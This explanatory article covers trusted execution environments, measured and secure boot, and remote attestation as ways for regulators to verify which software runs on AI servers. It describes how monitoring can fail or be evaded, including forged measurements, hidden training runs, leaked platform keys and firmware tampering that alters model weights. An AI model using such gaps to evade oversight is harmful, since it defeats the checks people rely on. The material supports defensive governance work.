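# Trusted execution environments and secure boot for monitoring AI workloads

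## What trusted execution environments, secure boot and attestation do

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer, designed to keep the rest of the machine and its administrator from reading or changing the program inside it or that program's data. Secure boot is a start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if it carries a valid signature. Attestation is a report of the software the hardware loaded, signed with a key tied to the chip so that someone elsewhere can check it. Phone makers and cloud companies have used these tools for years to protect payments, fingerprints and customers' data. AI governance researchers are interested in them because together they could let an outsider confirm what an AI system is running without seeing its users' conversations or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

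Without these tools, an outsider has little evidence of what a server is running, because whoever administers the server can normally read and alter everything on it. The kernel, the most privileged part of the operating system, controls all the memory. A rented cloud machine also depends on a hypervisor, which creates the virtual computers that customers rent and can normally read their memory. Encrypting the disk and the network connection does not prevent this, since an ordinary program has to decrypt data before it can work on them. So if a company states that a server runs a particular model with a particular safety filter switched on, a regulator has to take the company's word for it. Logs are not sufficient proof, because an administrator who can swap the model can also falsify the logs.

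### The parties and the threat model

These technologies involve four parties. The developer writes the software and often owns the model. The operator, which may be a cloud company or the developer itself, runs the machine and has administrative or physical access to it. The user sends prompts. The verifier checks an attestation, and could be an app on the user's phone, an auditor or a regulator.

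A developer who rents servers wants to hide the model's weights from the operator and from users. Users want to hide their prompts from the operator and quite possibly from the developer. The operator wants to prove to both that it has not tampered with anything, since customers with medical or financial data may not rent the machine otherwise. The verifier wants proof of which program handles the prompts but doesn't need to read them. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that an auditor's check closely resembles the one a private chat service's app already makes when it opens a session. Companies build that check because customers want privacy, so a regulator might be able to reuse it.

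Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data while a program is processing them. The Confidential Computing Consortium is an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Its 2022 paper, *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing*, requires a TEE to prevent unauthorised parties from viewing or altering the data inside it, or altering the code. The possible unauthorised parties it lists include other programs, the host's operating system and hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider, the owner of the infrastructure and anyone else with physical access.

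The same document sets a more limited aim, which is to make the operator's route to the data no longer "economically or logically viable". The consortium concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may still consider an attack worthwhile. The scope includes attacks by software on the host, attacks on the attestation protocol and the cryptography, and basic physical attacks such as listening to the wires between processor and memory. It excludes long, invasive work on the chip itself and sabotage of the processor at the factory. Protection against some other attacks varies from chip to chip, for instance when an operator feeds a TEE an old copy of the TEE's data. These limits are probably acceptable to a hospital renting cloud servers, but a regulator watching a company that owns the building where the servers run has more reason to worry about physical attacks.

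A TEE also does not guarantee that the program inside it keeps running. Reshetova and Bilbao, in *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, treat the host as a possible adversary but leave denial of service out of their threat model, because the host still allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withhold them at any time. The host can therefore easily switch off a safety monitor inside a TEE, and the outsider can at best notice that the monitor's reports have stopped.

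Side channels are the other persistent weakness. These are effects observable from outside, such as timing or power use, that depend on the secret inside. The consortium's example is a cryptographic routine that does extra work for every 1 in a secret key and none for every 0. Someone who can't read the key directly can still work it out by measuring the processor's power use precisely enough. The programmer can fix this leak by adding dummy work for the zeros, so the consortium spreads responsibility for side channels across chip makers, other suppliers and application developers.

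Homomorphic encryption and zero-knowledge proofs are purely mathematical alternatives to TEEs. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stay encrypted throughout, but it is slow and cannot by itself show that the operator ran the right program. A zero-knowledge proof can show that an output came from a particular model without revealing the model, though Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. TEEs run much closer to normal speed, but everyone involved has to trust the hardware.

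### Keeping the administrator out of memory

Processors have long enforced levels of privilege. An application cannot read the kernel's memory, but the kernel can read the application's, and the hypervisor can read both. In a TEE, the hardware also isolates a region of memory so that only the program it belongs to can access it. Even the most privileged software cannot override this restriction. ARM's TrustZone, for example, divides memory into a secure "world" and a normal one, and blocks the normal world from accessing the secure one. A running instance of a TEE is called an enclave.

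That rule governs requests that pass through the processor, but most of a computer's memory sits on separate chips, and someone with physical access could tap the wires that carry data to them. In many TEEs, the processor therefore also encrypts data on the way to the memory chips and decrypts them on the way back, so they are readable only inside the processor. The hardware generates the encryption key and keeps it in protected registers that no software can read at any privilege level. A hypervisor can still decide which memory a customer gets and watch which addresses the program touches and when, but it can read the contents only as ciphertext.

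The manufacturer also fuses a unique key into the chip's silicon. This key identifies the chip rather than encrypting customer data, and the hardware uses it to certify the attestation keys that sign reports. (The actual arrangement involves more keys and components.) Someone who obtained an attestation key could sign false reports about software that never ran, whereas a memory key would let them read data on that machine.

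The smaller kind of TEE, an enclave, holds a single application, which developers normally have to adapt with a special toolkit. The larger kind, a confidential virtual machine, holds a whole virtual computer with its own operating system and runs existing software with little change. However, it adds an entire kernel to the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A flaw in that kernel can undo the hardware's protection. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory that the main processor does not control, so the protection has to extend to those chips as well.

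### From power-on to application

Isolation keeps the operator out of a running program but does not show that the right program started. Showing that requires checks that begin at power-on, when the processor first runs code stored in its read-only memory. This code loads the firmware, which sets up the memory and attached devices. The firmware loads the bootloader, which finds and loads the kernel. The kernel, with a hypervisor on cloud machines, then starts applications such as the engine that runs an AI model.

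Each stage of the boot process loads the next and so has complete control over it. Malware in an early stage can therefore survive any change made to later ones. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example of LoJax, malware discovered in 2018. It was stored in the firmware, so it persisted when the owner reinstalled the operating system, and virus scanners running in the kernel could not see it. Every chain of checks starts from a root of trust, the component on which all later checks depend, which is usually fixed code and a key in the chip. The report recommends keeping the root of trust as small as possible. It also notes that fixed hardware is harder for attackers to change than firmware, but the manufacturer may be unable to patch it.

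Secure boot and measured boot can both build on that root. In secure boot, each stage checks the signature on the next and stops if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage computes a hash of the next, records it in a protected place, and runs the next stage whatever the hash was. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* says that many security designs combine the two.

The difference between secure boot and measured boot matters a lot to an outsider. Secure boot blocks unsigned software, but a remote regulator can't see this happening, and the machine's owner may decide which signatures count. NSA (2019), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a custom mode in which the owner controls this. Even the standard settings are permissive. In December 2025 the NSA described them as blocking unsigned and unknown boot software while allowing many mainstream operating systems.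 Measured boot doesn't block anything, but it leaves evidence, which on ordinary servers includes the secure boot settings.

The evidence takes the form of hashes. A hash function H turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, 256 bits for the common SHA-256. A different file gives a different number for all practical purposes, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a second file with the same one. A measurement, in this field, is the hash of the software and settings that the machine loaded. One register can hold the measurement of a whole start-up chain, because each new entry goes in on top of the old value:

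M_new = H(M_old || H(next stage))

The symbol || means joining two values end to end. *Windows Measured Boot* gives the same rule for the registers of a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in most modern PCs and servers.

Real hash values are unwieldy, so this example applies the rule with a toy hash. The hash starts at 5. For each number in the input, it multiplies the running value by 31, adds the number, and keeps only the last three digits. In this example, the firmware consists of the bytes 12, 40 and 7, the bootloader of 88, 3 and 51, and the kernel of 19, 64 and 25. Hashing the firmware gives 5 × 31 + 12 = 167, then 167 × 31 + 40 = 5217, which is cut to 217, and finally 217 × 31 + 7 = 6734, which is cut to 734. The register begins at 0, so its first new value is the hash of the pair 0 and 734, which is 539. The table continues through the kernel, then repeats the start-up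 with one bootloader byte changed from 3 to 4.

| Stage | Hash of stage | Register afterwards | Hash of stage, bootloader altered | Register afterwards, bootloader altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 734 | 539 | 734 | 539 |
| Bootloader | 667 | 181 | 698 | 212 |
| Kernel | 223 | 639 | 223 | 600 |

The kernel is identical in both runs, but the final value is 600 instead of the expected 639 because each value depends on all the earlier ones. Software can add an entry to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value. The firmware records the bootloader before the bootloader runs, so an altered bootloader cannot prevent its own entry.

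The altered bootloader could still report a false hash for the kernel. With the toy hash, if it reports 262 instead of 223, the register returns to 639 and the alteration goes undetected. The toy hash has only a thousand possible values, so a search would quickly find the false value that works. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, which is too many to search in practice.

A verifier can tell from the final number that something changed, but not what. Machines therefore usually also keep a log of the individual entries, and the verifier can apply the rule to the log to check whether it produces the value in the register. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues note in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineers' reference text on attestation, that a TPM does not collect measurements itself. Another component has to supply them, and if the first such component supplies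 false measurements, the register stores a false history. With a confidential virtual machine, the processor and its security firmware measure the initial memory contents at launch, so the verifier no longer has to trust much of the operator's own start-up software.

### One attestation, step by step

A record inside a machine is useful to an outsider only if it can get out without the operator altering it on the way. Protocols differ in their details. A typical exchange between a verifier and a confidential virtual machine runs like this:

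1. The verifier generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and sends it. Without one, the operator could replay an old report from a day when the machine was running approved software. A date stamp would be a poor substitute, because many TEEs have no clock that the operator cannot interfere with.
2. The program in the enclave creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and passes the public key to the hardware together with the nonce.
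3. The hardware puts the measurement, the versions of its own firmware, the nonce and the public key into a report and signs the whole with its attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and then the certificates behind it. One certificate vouches for the attestation key, another vouches for the key that signed the first, and so on up to a root certificate of the chip maker, which the verifier already has. Without this chain the verifier would know only that some key had signed something.
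5. The verifier compares the measurement with the value it expects, and the firmware versions with the list of versions that have known flaws.
6. If everything matches, the verifier uses the public key from the report to set up an encrypted channel. Only the enclave holds the private key, so the channel ends inside the enclave and the operator, who carries the traffic, sees ciphertext.

If the report did not contain the public key from the third step, an operator could forward a genuine report from an uncompromised machine and then receive the user's data on a different one.

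A model's owner can use the same exchange to protect the weights. *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a NIST draft (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), describes a prototype that runs an encrypted model on sample health data in a rented confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine starts without the model's key. It obtains a report and sends it to an attestation service run by Intel, which checks the report and returns a signed token. The virtual machine passes the token to a key broker, which checks the token's values against its own policy, and a separate key store applies a second policy. If both checks pass, the broker sends the model's key, encrypted so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it. If someone has altered the software in a way the policies cover, the values don't match and the model stays encrypted.

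ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, wants attestation and decryption linked in this way, but says that mature software for it is lacking. The prototype also shows how trust can become concentrated in one company. Birkholz and colleagues treat appraising a report and acting on the result as separate roles. Here Intel appraises the report and also made the chip, so anyone who accepts the token is trusting Intel for both the hardware and the appraisal.

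These parts took about two decades to develop. The first deployed TPMs date from 2003, and by 2006 laptops shipped with them. They could record a start-up sequence and protect keys but could not run arbitrary programs. ARM's TrustZone added an isolated area to phone processors, which came to protect fingerprints, payments and films. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which provide enclaves for single applications, followed in 2015, first on PC processors. Gloria Z describes TrustZone and early SGX as having little memory and needing purpose-built software, which ruled out anything like a large AI model. AMD began encrypting the memory of whole virtual machines in 2016. Its SEV-SNP (2021) and Intel's TDX (2023) made confidential virtual machines a product that cloud companies rent out, and Nvidia introduced a confidential mode with its H100 graphics processors in 2022.

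### What a valid report leaves open

A report that passes every check shows that, some time after the verifier sent its random number, a genuine chip of a known type, with known firmware, signed a record showing that this particular software had started on it. The report does not establish who owns the machine or which building it is in. Birkholz and colleagues give the related example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network. The manufacturer's assurance that a device is genuine does not help the company distinguish its laptops from anyone else's.

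Even the narrow statement depends on the chip maker. Gloria Z stresses that anyone who holds a chip's attestation key, or can certify new ones, could produce valid reports for any software without having the chip. Makers can fix some flaws in the trusted computing base with an update, and later reports show the new version. The update helps only if the verifier tracks new versions and stops accepting reports that show the old one.

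Another gap is that the machine's state may change immediately after it produces a report. Requesting a new report every minute does not fully solve this. If an attacker takes over the kernel an hour after launch, each new report still contains the same launch measurement. In one effort to improve on this, MITRE (2026), a US research organisation, published a draft threat model for continuous attestation, but the draft leaves testing its proposed defences against a real implementation to future work.

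A measurement includes only what the designers chose to hash, so a settings file outside it can change how a measured program behaves. The operator can also start a second virtual machine beside the first, and the first one's report won't cover it. Products also differ in how much they use these mechanisms. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) describes a set of capabilities that a customer can adopt on a server, across a network or inside the application, with more security at each level of integration. The label "confidential computing" on a service is therefore no evidence that anyone checks an attestation. ANSSI judges that the technology is not sufficient by itself to secure an entire system.

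The largest gap is that attestation doesn't check whether what the program does is acceptable. Gloria Z gives the example of a personal assistant bot that runs in an enclave on a rented server. The hardware is sound, the measurement matches, and the operator can't see anything inside the enclave. But the bot gets its answers from a commercial AI model elsewhere, so its code sends the user's prompts out of the enclave to another company. Attestation would still succeed, because the bot is running the expected code. A matching hash is useful only if someone has examined the program and decided that it should be allowed to run.

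## Why only approved programs should run inside

A TEE hides its contents from everyone outside, whatever program it runs. The isolation that stops a cloud administrator from reading a patient's record also stops an inspector from examining a forbidden training run. Security writers raised this problem before it became a concern in AI governance. A year before Intel's SGX reached the market, Virus Bulletin (2014) expected SGX to matter to malware authors as well as to defenders. *Attacking the Intel Secure Enclave*, a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, criticizes Intel and AMD for assuming that enclaves would hold only trustworthy code.

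The concern in AI governance is an operator like the one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which owns the hardware and tries to hide unauthorised training from a regulator. Such an operator could hide the training inside a TEE and truthfully tell the regulator that the encryption protects its customers. Letting someone read customers' code and data would show whether the operator was hiding training, but *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) calls that kind of access undesirable even for cloud companies.

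Isolation also does not stop a program from sending out its own data, as the assistant bot did when it passed its user's prompts to an outside model. In Gloria Z's words, "you can't have privacy without integrity". The user and the inspector can therefore each rely on a TEE only if they know which programs can run in it and someone they trust has reviewed those programs.

### What an inspector sees

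Suppose an operator is licensed to answer users' questions with an existing model but not to train new ones. It has two identical servers, each running a confidential virtual machine. Server A runs inference software, which feeds prompts to a model and returns the answers, and the inspector has read its source code. For each request, the software logs the time, the model's hash and the computing power used, and it regularly adds a summary to a tamper-evident public log. Gloria Z proposes a similar logging policy. Server B runs a program the inspector has never seen.

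The inspector sends each server a random number and gets back a report. Both reports have valid signatures and list current firmware, and both servers' memory and network traffic look like random bytes. The inspector can tell the servers apart only by their measurements. Using the three-digit toy hashes from the boot example, server A's measurement is 639, which is on the inspector's list, and server B's is 600, which isn't.

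Knowing that 639 belongs to the reviewed program, the inspector can reason from its source code without reading any prompts. If every request has to pass through the logger, the log is complete for that virtual machine, and if the program contains no way to train a model, it isn't training one. By contrast, 600 shows only that a genuine chip started some program, which could be a training run or server A's software with a typo corrected. Server B can publish a log too, but without reviewed code behind it, that log is no more reliable than the operator's word. The inspector can't treat 600 as proof of a violation, but can insist that the operator submit a program for review before running it.

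This reasoning would fail if the reviewed program could load other programs. A tool that runs whatever code the operator types in would have the same measurement every time. Cloud systems have a similar problem. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a confidential version of Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Each machine starts first and downloads its programs afterwards, so the launch measurement doesn't include them. Two workloads on the same machine can therefore have the same attestation while running different code, according to *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a blog post by Confidential AI, the company that makes C8s. One remedy in C8s is to put a list of permitted programs, or the public key of whoever may sign them, inside the part that the hardware measures, so that the measurement limits what can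 start later.

### Three ways to enforce approval

The machine can block unapproved code at start-up, clients can refuse to interact with that code, or the model's owner can withhold the key to the weights.

| | Start-up check | Client check | Key release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | Holder of the signing key, usually the chip vendor | Each client, or whoever supplies its list | Holder of the decryption key, usually the model's owner |
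| What happens on failure | The program doesn't start | The program runs without that client's data | The program runs without the weights |
| How updates work | The key holder signs the new version | Every client adds the new measurement | The key holder adds the new measurement to its policy |
| How revocation works | Every machine has to block the old version | Every client deletes the old measurement | The key holder refuses the next request |
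| Does it stop an operator from training its own model? | Yes, if the operator can't disable it or sign its own code | No | No |

The start-up check in the last row matters most for governance because only it can block a secret training run. Client checks can't stop one because a training run has no clients to refuse it, and key release can't because an operator that trains a model from scratch doesn't need anyone else's weights. Companies build client checks and key release because they work well for protecting users and model owners.

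*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that secure boot controls a chip's firmware and operating system, which can restrict everything the chip does afterwards. The chip vendor normally approves this software, but the report suggests that it may be feasible to transfer that authority to a chosen verifier. Ordinary servers keep databases of accepted and rejected signatures for this purpose. A signature check alone would still accept an old version with a known flaw. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes rollback protection, in which the chip stores a version number in secure memory and runs only firmware with a higher number. It also warns that secure boot is not completely resistant to physical attacks.

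Approval could also apply to individual jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that work only when a verifier has signed the specific workload, and estimates that this is two to five years away. The verifier might need substantial access to the developer's algorithms to judge a workload. A cruder option is firmware that allows only certain functions, for instance by blocking training spread over more than 16 GPUs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips that need a digital licence to operate could detect counterfeit licences if the licence provider's public key were stored in memory that nobody can modify. A permanent key would also make it very hard to replace a provider who abused the position.

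*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how up to date the list of accepted measurements is. It also matters who does the checking. Eisoldt (2025), in *SoK*, examined how much influence the leading cloud providers have over attestation in their own confidential computing products, and concluded that the products contradict the providers' claims, because confidential computing is supposed to remove the need to trust the provider.

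Before releasing a key, the key broker in Asad and colleagues' design checks the virtual machine's attestation, like the broker in the NIST prototype. It also checks that the program is on a signed list and that this key may go to this combination of virtual machine and program. By default, the model's owner then runs a second check and can refuse any release. Confidential AI adds that the same program started with different settings gets the encrypted weights but no key. This closes one of the gaps that measuring only the program file would leave.

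The broker revokes a program's access by not renewing its short-lived certificate. A program has to attest again to renew, and if the owner of the list has removed its measurement, it loses its connection to the other programs when the certificate expires. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that re-attests roughly every 72 minutes, so a newly banned version could stay in service for about that long. Nobody can recall a key that an enclave has already received. If the C8s broker fails, running programs continue until their certificates expire, but new ones can't join.

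The methods can be combined. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), the user and the owner of an adapter (a small set of weights that modifies a larger model) check the same enclave separately, each against its own policy. The user sends prompts and the owner sends the adapter's key, each only after its own check succeeds.

### What approval takes

A reviewer needs to read the source code, but the hardware measures the compiled program. Gloria Z notes that published source and a hash mean little unless an auditor can confirm that the hash came from that source. A reproducible build solves this. Anyone who compiles the source gets the same file, byte for byte, and can calculate the expected measurement. This requires fixing the exact version of every input, including the compiler and libraries. Even a date that the compiler writes into the file would change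 the hash. Gloria Z says that fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm.

The usual substitute is a trusted builder, such as GitHub's automated build service, which signs a statement that given source code produced a given file. Asad and colleagues run the builder inside a TEE, so the hardware signs a record of the build's inputs and outputs. The verifier then has to trust the builder's code and the chip maker instead of a build company.

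The third requirement is a public log of versions. Without one, an operator could give a single user a version with a back door while everyone else got the reviewed one. Apple publishes such a log for its Private Cloud Compute service. The C8s broker currently reports only the current list and the one before it, and its designers leave a full append-only history to future work. If the list changed three times between an inspector's visits, the inspector would miss one version.

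Private inference designs often leave out remote login, command shells and tools for installing software, which gives reviewers less to read and removes ways of changing the system after launch. Reviewers still miss things, and the November 2026 breaches at Phala and NEAR AI involved faults in attested software. Trade secrets also make review harder. Gloria Z thinks the weights and prompts could stay secret, since they are only the numbers the code works on, but is unsure whether anyone can judge inference software without seeing all of it. A regulator could read the code in confidence, but the public would then have to trust the regulator.

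### Who should hold the list

An approval list gives its holder power over what other people's computers can do. The free-software activist Richard Stallman objected to this in his 2002 essay *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, which proposed the name "treacherous computing" for machines that keep keys secret from their owners and download rules about which programs may run. In a 2015 postscript, he judged the security chips then in PCs harmless because they had failed at remote attestation. By 2022 newer chips supported it, and he considered the threat real. His example was Google's Play Integrity, which checks that a phone runs an official version of Android and already prevented some banking apps from working on GrapheneOS, a modified version.

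Schoen's *Trusted Computing* (2003), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the hardware improved security and objected mainly to attestation. A program's hash changes whether a virus or the owner alters the program, so a website could lock out either. Microsoft's MSN had briefly refused to serve other companies' browsers, and people got around this by making their browser identify itself as Microsoft's. Attestation would make that impossible and so help large vendors keep out rivals. Schoen proposed an owner override, which would let someone physically at the machine make it report any software they chose. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* called this a simple fix, and Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* agreed that it would remove most of the harm and keep most of the benefit.

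An owner override would defeat the purpose of monitoring AI, however, because the owner is the party under inspection and could make server B report 639. Anyone who wants this kind of monitoring therefore has to defend the feature that Schoen wanted to remove.

One defence is that whether the restriction is objectionable depends on who is checking whom. Fedora Project's *An introduction to SGX enclaves* distinguishes between the parties that sign, run and verify the software. When SGX enforces copy protection on Blu-ray discs, a company controls the people who bought them, which the project calls hostile to users. With a confidential virtual machine, the customer checks the company renting out the server. A regulator inspecting a data centre is somewhere in between, since the check works against the owner, but the owner is a large company rather than a household. *Verifying International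 Agreements on AI* covers only clusters with the power of thousands of high-end chips, partly because a much lower threshold could intrude on consumer hardware.

That defence works only if the rules stay limited to data centres. Some commenters on Gloria Z's 2026 essay doubted that they would. One expected governments to turn privacy-preserving monitoring into ordinary surveillance, and another, citing decades of copy protection, wanted to abandon the technology. A third instead wanted every new cutting-edge GPU to run only centrally approved software, just as iPhones run only approved apps. The essay argues that inspectors could check how software handles data without seeing the data, and that outsiders could use the same method to check that a government isn't misusing AI for surveillance.

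A vendor's control over software can be reduced, as it was with Intel's SGX. Intel originally kept a list of approved enclave signers, and developers had to submit materials to get on it. Sakkinen (2019) recalls in *SGX Upstreaming Story* that the first attempt to add SGX to Linux, in 2016, allowed only enclaves Intel had approved. Linux now supports SGX only on hardware that leaves this decision to the kernel, according to *Software Guard eXtensions (SGX)* in the current kernel documentation. But attestation still depends on Intel's certificates.

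The operator should not control a regulator's list of approved programs. In C8s the operator signs the list, which is fine for a company protecting itself from its cloud provider but proves little to someone investigating that company. A chip vendor could use the list against competitors, and a single government could use it to shut down another country's AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes chips that would begin a training run only after all the parties had cryptographically approved it. No party could then approve a run alone, but any of them could block one.

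A threshold of approvals is more flexible. *EigenAI* (2026) splits a decryption key among n holders so that any t of them can rebuild it, and each holder releases its share only to an enclave running approved software. If approvals worked the same way, n − t + 1 refusals would block a program. With seven signatories and a threshold of five, three could block a program and five could collude to approve anything. Lowering the threshold makes blocking harder and collusion easier.

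*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests letting the monitored party license its own chips while the verifier watches every approval but has no veto. Rival countries would probably find this arrangement the easiest to accept, because it could reveal a violation without letting either side switch off the other's computers.

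## How UEFI Secure Boot decides what a server may start

An approval list works only if something on the machine enforces it. Most servers and PCs already enforce one at start-up through UEFI Secure Boot. UEFI (Unified Extensible Firmware Interface) is the industry standard for the firmware that starts a computer. Computer makers and Microsoft normally decide which signatures the firmware accepts. Secure Boot has been in use for more than a decade, so there is a long record of how it fails and what it takes to keep it working.

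### Four stores of keys and hashes

The firmware keeps its policy in four stores, which NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) describes in detail.

| Store | Contents | Usual source | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key (PK) | One certificate | The computer's maker | Approves changes to the key exchange keys, and can approve changes to both lists |
| Key exchange keys (KEK) | A few certificates | The maker and Microsoft | Approve changes to both lists |
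| Allowed signatures (DB) | Certificates and some hashes | Microsoft, the maker and sometimes other software companies | Lets matching software run |
| Forbidden signatures (DBX) | Mostly hashes | Mostly Microsoft | Blocks matching software |

Whether a program runs depends only on the two lists. Because the keys control who may edit those lists, whoever holds the private half of the platform key can get any program accepted. A manufacturer may use the same platform key for every machine it sells. The NSA considers a separate key for each machine more secure, but someone then has to sign certain changes machine by machine.

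Before running a file, the firmware compares it with the forbidden list and then with the allowed list. It blocks anything on the forbidden list, even a file with an accepted signature, and it blocks anything that matches neither list. Applied to five bootloaders, the rule gives these results:

| Bootloader | On the forbidden list? | Accepted signature? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | No | Yes | Runs |
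| Current version with one byte altered | No | No, the signature no longer fits the file | Blocked |
| Version signed by an unknown company | No | No | Blocked |
| Old version with a known flaw, revoked | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| Old version with a known flaw, not yet revoked | No | Yes | Runs |

Secure Boot doesn't check the first code a server runs, which initialises the hardware before Secure Boot is active. A separate mechanism has to check that code. On many Intel machines this is Boot Guard, which relies on a hash of the maker's signing key fused into the hardware. Binarly (2025), a firmware security company's review of leaked keys, notes that this hash is hard to change afterwards, which makes a leaked key hard to replace.

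Secure Boot begins in the second phase. The firmware checks the drivers for devices such as storage controllers and graphics hardware, then the boot manager and the bootloader. The bootloader takes over from there and usually checks the kernel. Many Linux systems add a small program called shim, which the firmware verifies using Microsoft's certificate. Shim accepts software signed by the Linux distributor, so the distributor doesn't need Microsoft's approval for each new kernel. Some kernels also check drivers as they load. However, the NSA notes that machines set to start quickly may skip checking files that they use often or that haven't changed.

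### What it protects on an AI server

On an AI server, Secure Boot protects the software that monitoring tools depend on. Suppose a regulator requires a program that logs how long each GPU is in use. The logger gets its figures from the kernel and the graphics driver, so an altered kernel could supply false figures without any change to the logger. If Secure Boot is working and the lists contain only trustworthy signers, the altered kernel won't start.

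Secure Boot checks a file only when it loads. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, published a report on what can happen afterwards. According to a passage quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), a component with enough privilege can change a model's weights or instructions in memory after the normal checks have finished. The report calls the resulting difference between the file that passed the checks and the model that is running an "integrity gap". Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that attackers could get in through firmware, memory controllers or management processors, but that the host machine is the easiest target. In one of the report's examples, a subtle change biases a coding model towards insecure code. Lyngaas (2026), in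 *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, reported for CNN that tampering with the hardware could lead chatbots to give faulty and dangerous answers.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells firmware security products and has announced that it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium, 2025). *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), the company's own account, presents the work as a demonstration of what a compromise could do, which is not evidence that attackers are already doing it. Still, the basic claim is hard to dispute, because the kernel on an ordinary server can write to any program's memory.

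### The firmware a TEE still depends on

A confidential virtual machine narrows that gap, because the host's operating system never has the unencrypted model and an auditor can leave that operating system out of the trusted computing base. The firmware is harder to leave out, and NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, which lists the parts of a confidential AI server, still requires validated UEFI and device firmware.

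Firmware inside the processor helps set up the isolation and produce the attestation reports, and the GPU's own firmware helps protect the GPU's memory. Someone who could load altered code into either chip might be able to read the enclave's data or forge its reports. Both chips therefore check signatures on their own firmware, separately from the UEFI lists.

The server's baseboard management controller is a small computer on the main board, with its own processor and firmware. Administrators use it to reconfigure the server remotely and install firmware, even when the server is off. It shouldn't be able to read a TEE's encrypted memory, but it can deliver firmware to other parts of the machine, which then depend on their own signature checks to reject altered code. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that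 the company's security researchers found in controller firmware used in data centres, and nine working exploits they developed.

According to GBHackers (2025), a flaw let someone with administrative access to a server's management controller take full control of a second controller, which manages the GPUs in NVIDIA's Hopper generation of servers. Possible consequences included theft of model weights. Altered controller firmware can also be hard to remove. Eclypsium showed in 2019 that malicious code there could survive reinstalling the operating system and remain when a cloud company passed the server to its next customer.

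Many owners don't maintain these controllers well. In July 2026 researchers found more than 36,000 that were reachable from the internet and still had a 13-year-old flaw (Plumb, 2026, *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*). The next month the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and others. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that 86,000 controllers were exposed to the internet. A careful AI company would keep its controllers off the public internet, but this gives little assurance to a regulator who distrusts the company, because the company's administrators have legitimate access to the controllers.

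### Test keys, faulty bootloaders and slow revocation

Signature checks also depend on who has the keys. In July 2024 Binarly disclosed a problem it named PKfail. American Megatrends (AMI), which writes firmware for many computer makers, had supplied test platform keys with the words "DO NOT TRUST" in the certificate name. Makers should have replaced these keys before selling their machines, but Binarly's *PKfail* found them in hundreds of products. The private half of one key had leaked in 2023, and anyone who had it could authorise changes to the lists on machines that used that key.

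Candid.Technology reports that more than 10% of the firmware images in Binarly's collection used an untrusted platform key. The affected images covered almost 900 devices, with the first released in May 2012 and the latest in June 2024. Binarly also set up a public checking service, where 791 of 10,095 uploaded images, or about 8%, were bad, according to the slides of a later conference talk, *PKfail* (2024). People chose what to upload, so this isn't a random sample, but the rate is close to that in Binarly's own collection.

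*Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), a notice from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, includes a statement from Fujitsu that its affected products were data-centre servers. Supermicro said its latest firmware fixed the problem. AMI said it provided the keys only for development. Its competitor Phoenix said that every independent firmware company had at some point had a customer who failed to replace test keys. UEFI had no automatic check to reject keys labelled as untrusted. Owners can install corrected firmware, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool for replacing the key.

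A properly controlled key can still sign faulty software. BootHole, a flaw disclosed in 2020 in the widely used Linux bootloader GRUB, let attackers run any code during start-up through a malformed settings file. The BlackLotus malware exploited a flaw in a signed Windows bootloader to turn off enforcement from that stage onwards. The NSA notes that affected machines still indicated that Secure Boot was active and enforcing.

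Developers fixed both bootloaders, but the old signed versions also had to go on the forbidden list, and some machines didn't have enough memory for all the entries. Banning their signing certificate would have taken less space but also blocked every good program signed with it. Patches and new checks inside the Windows bootloader eventually contained BlackLotus.

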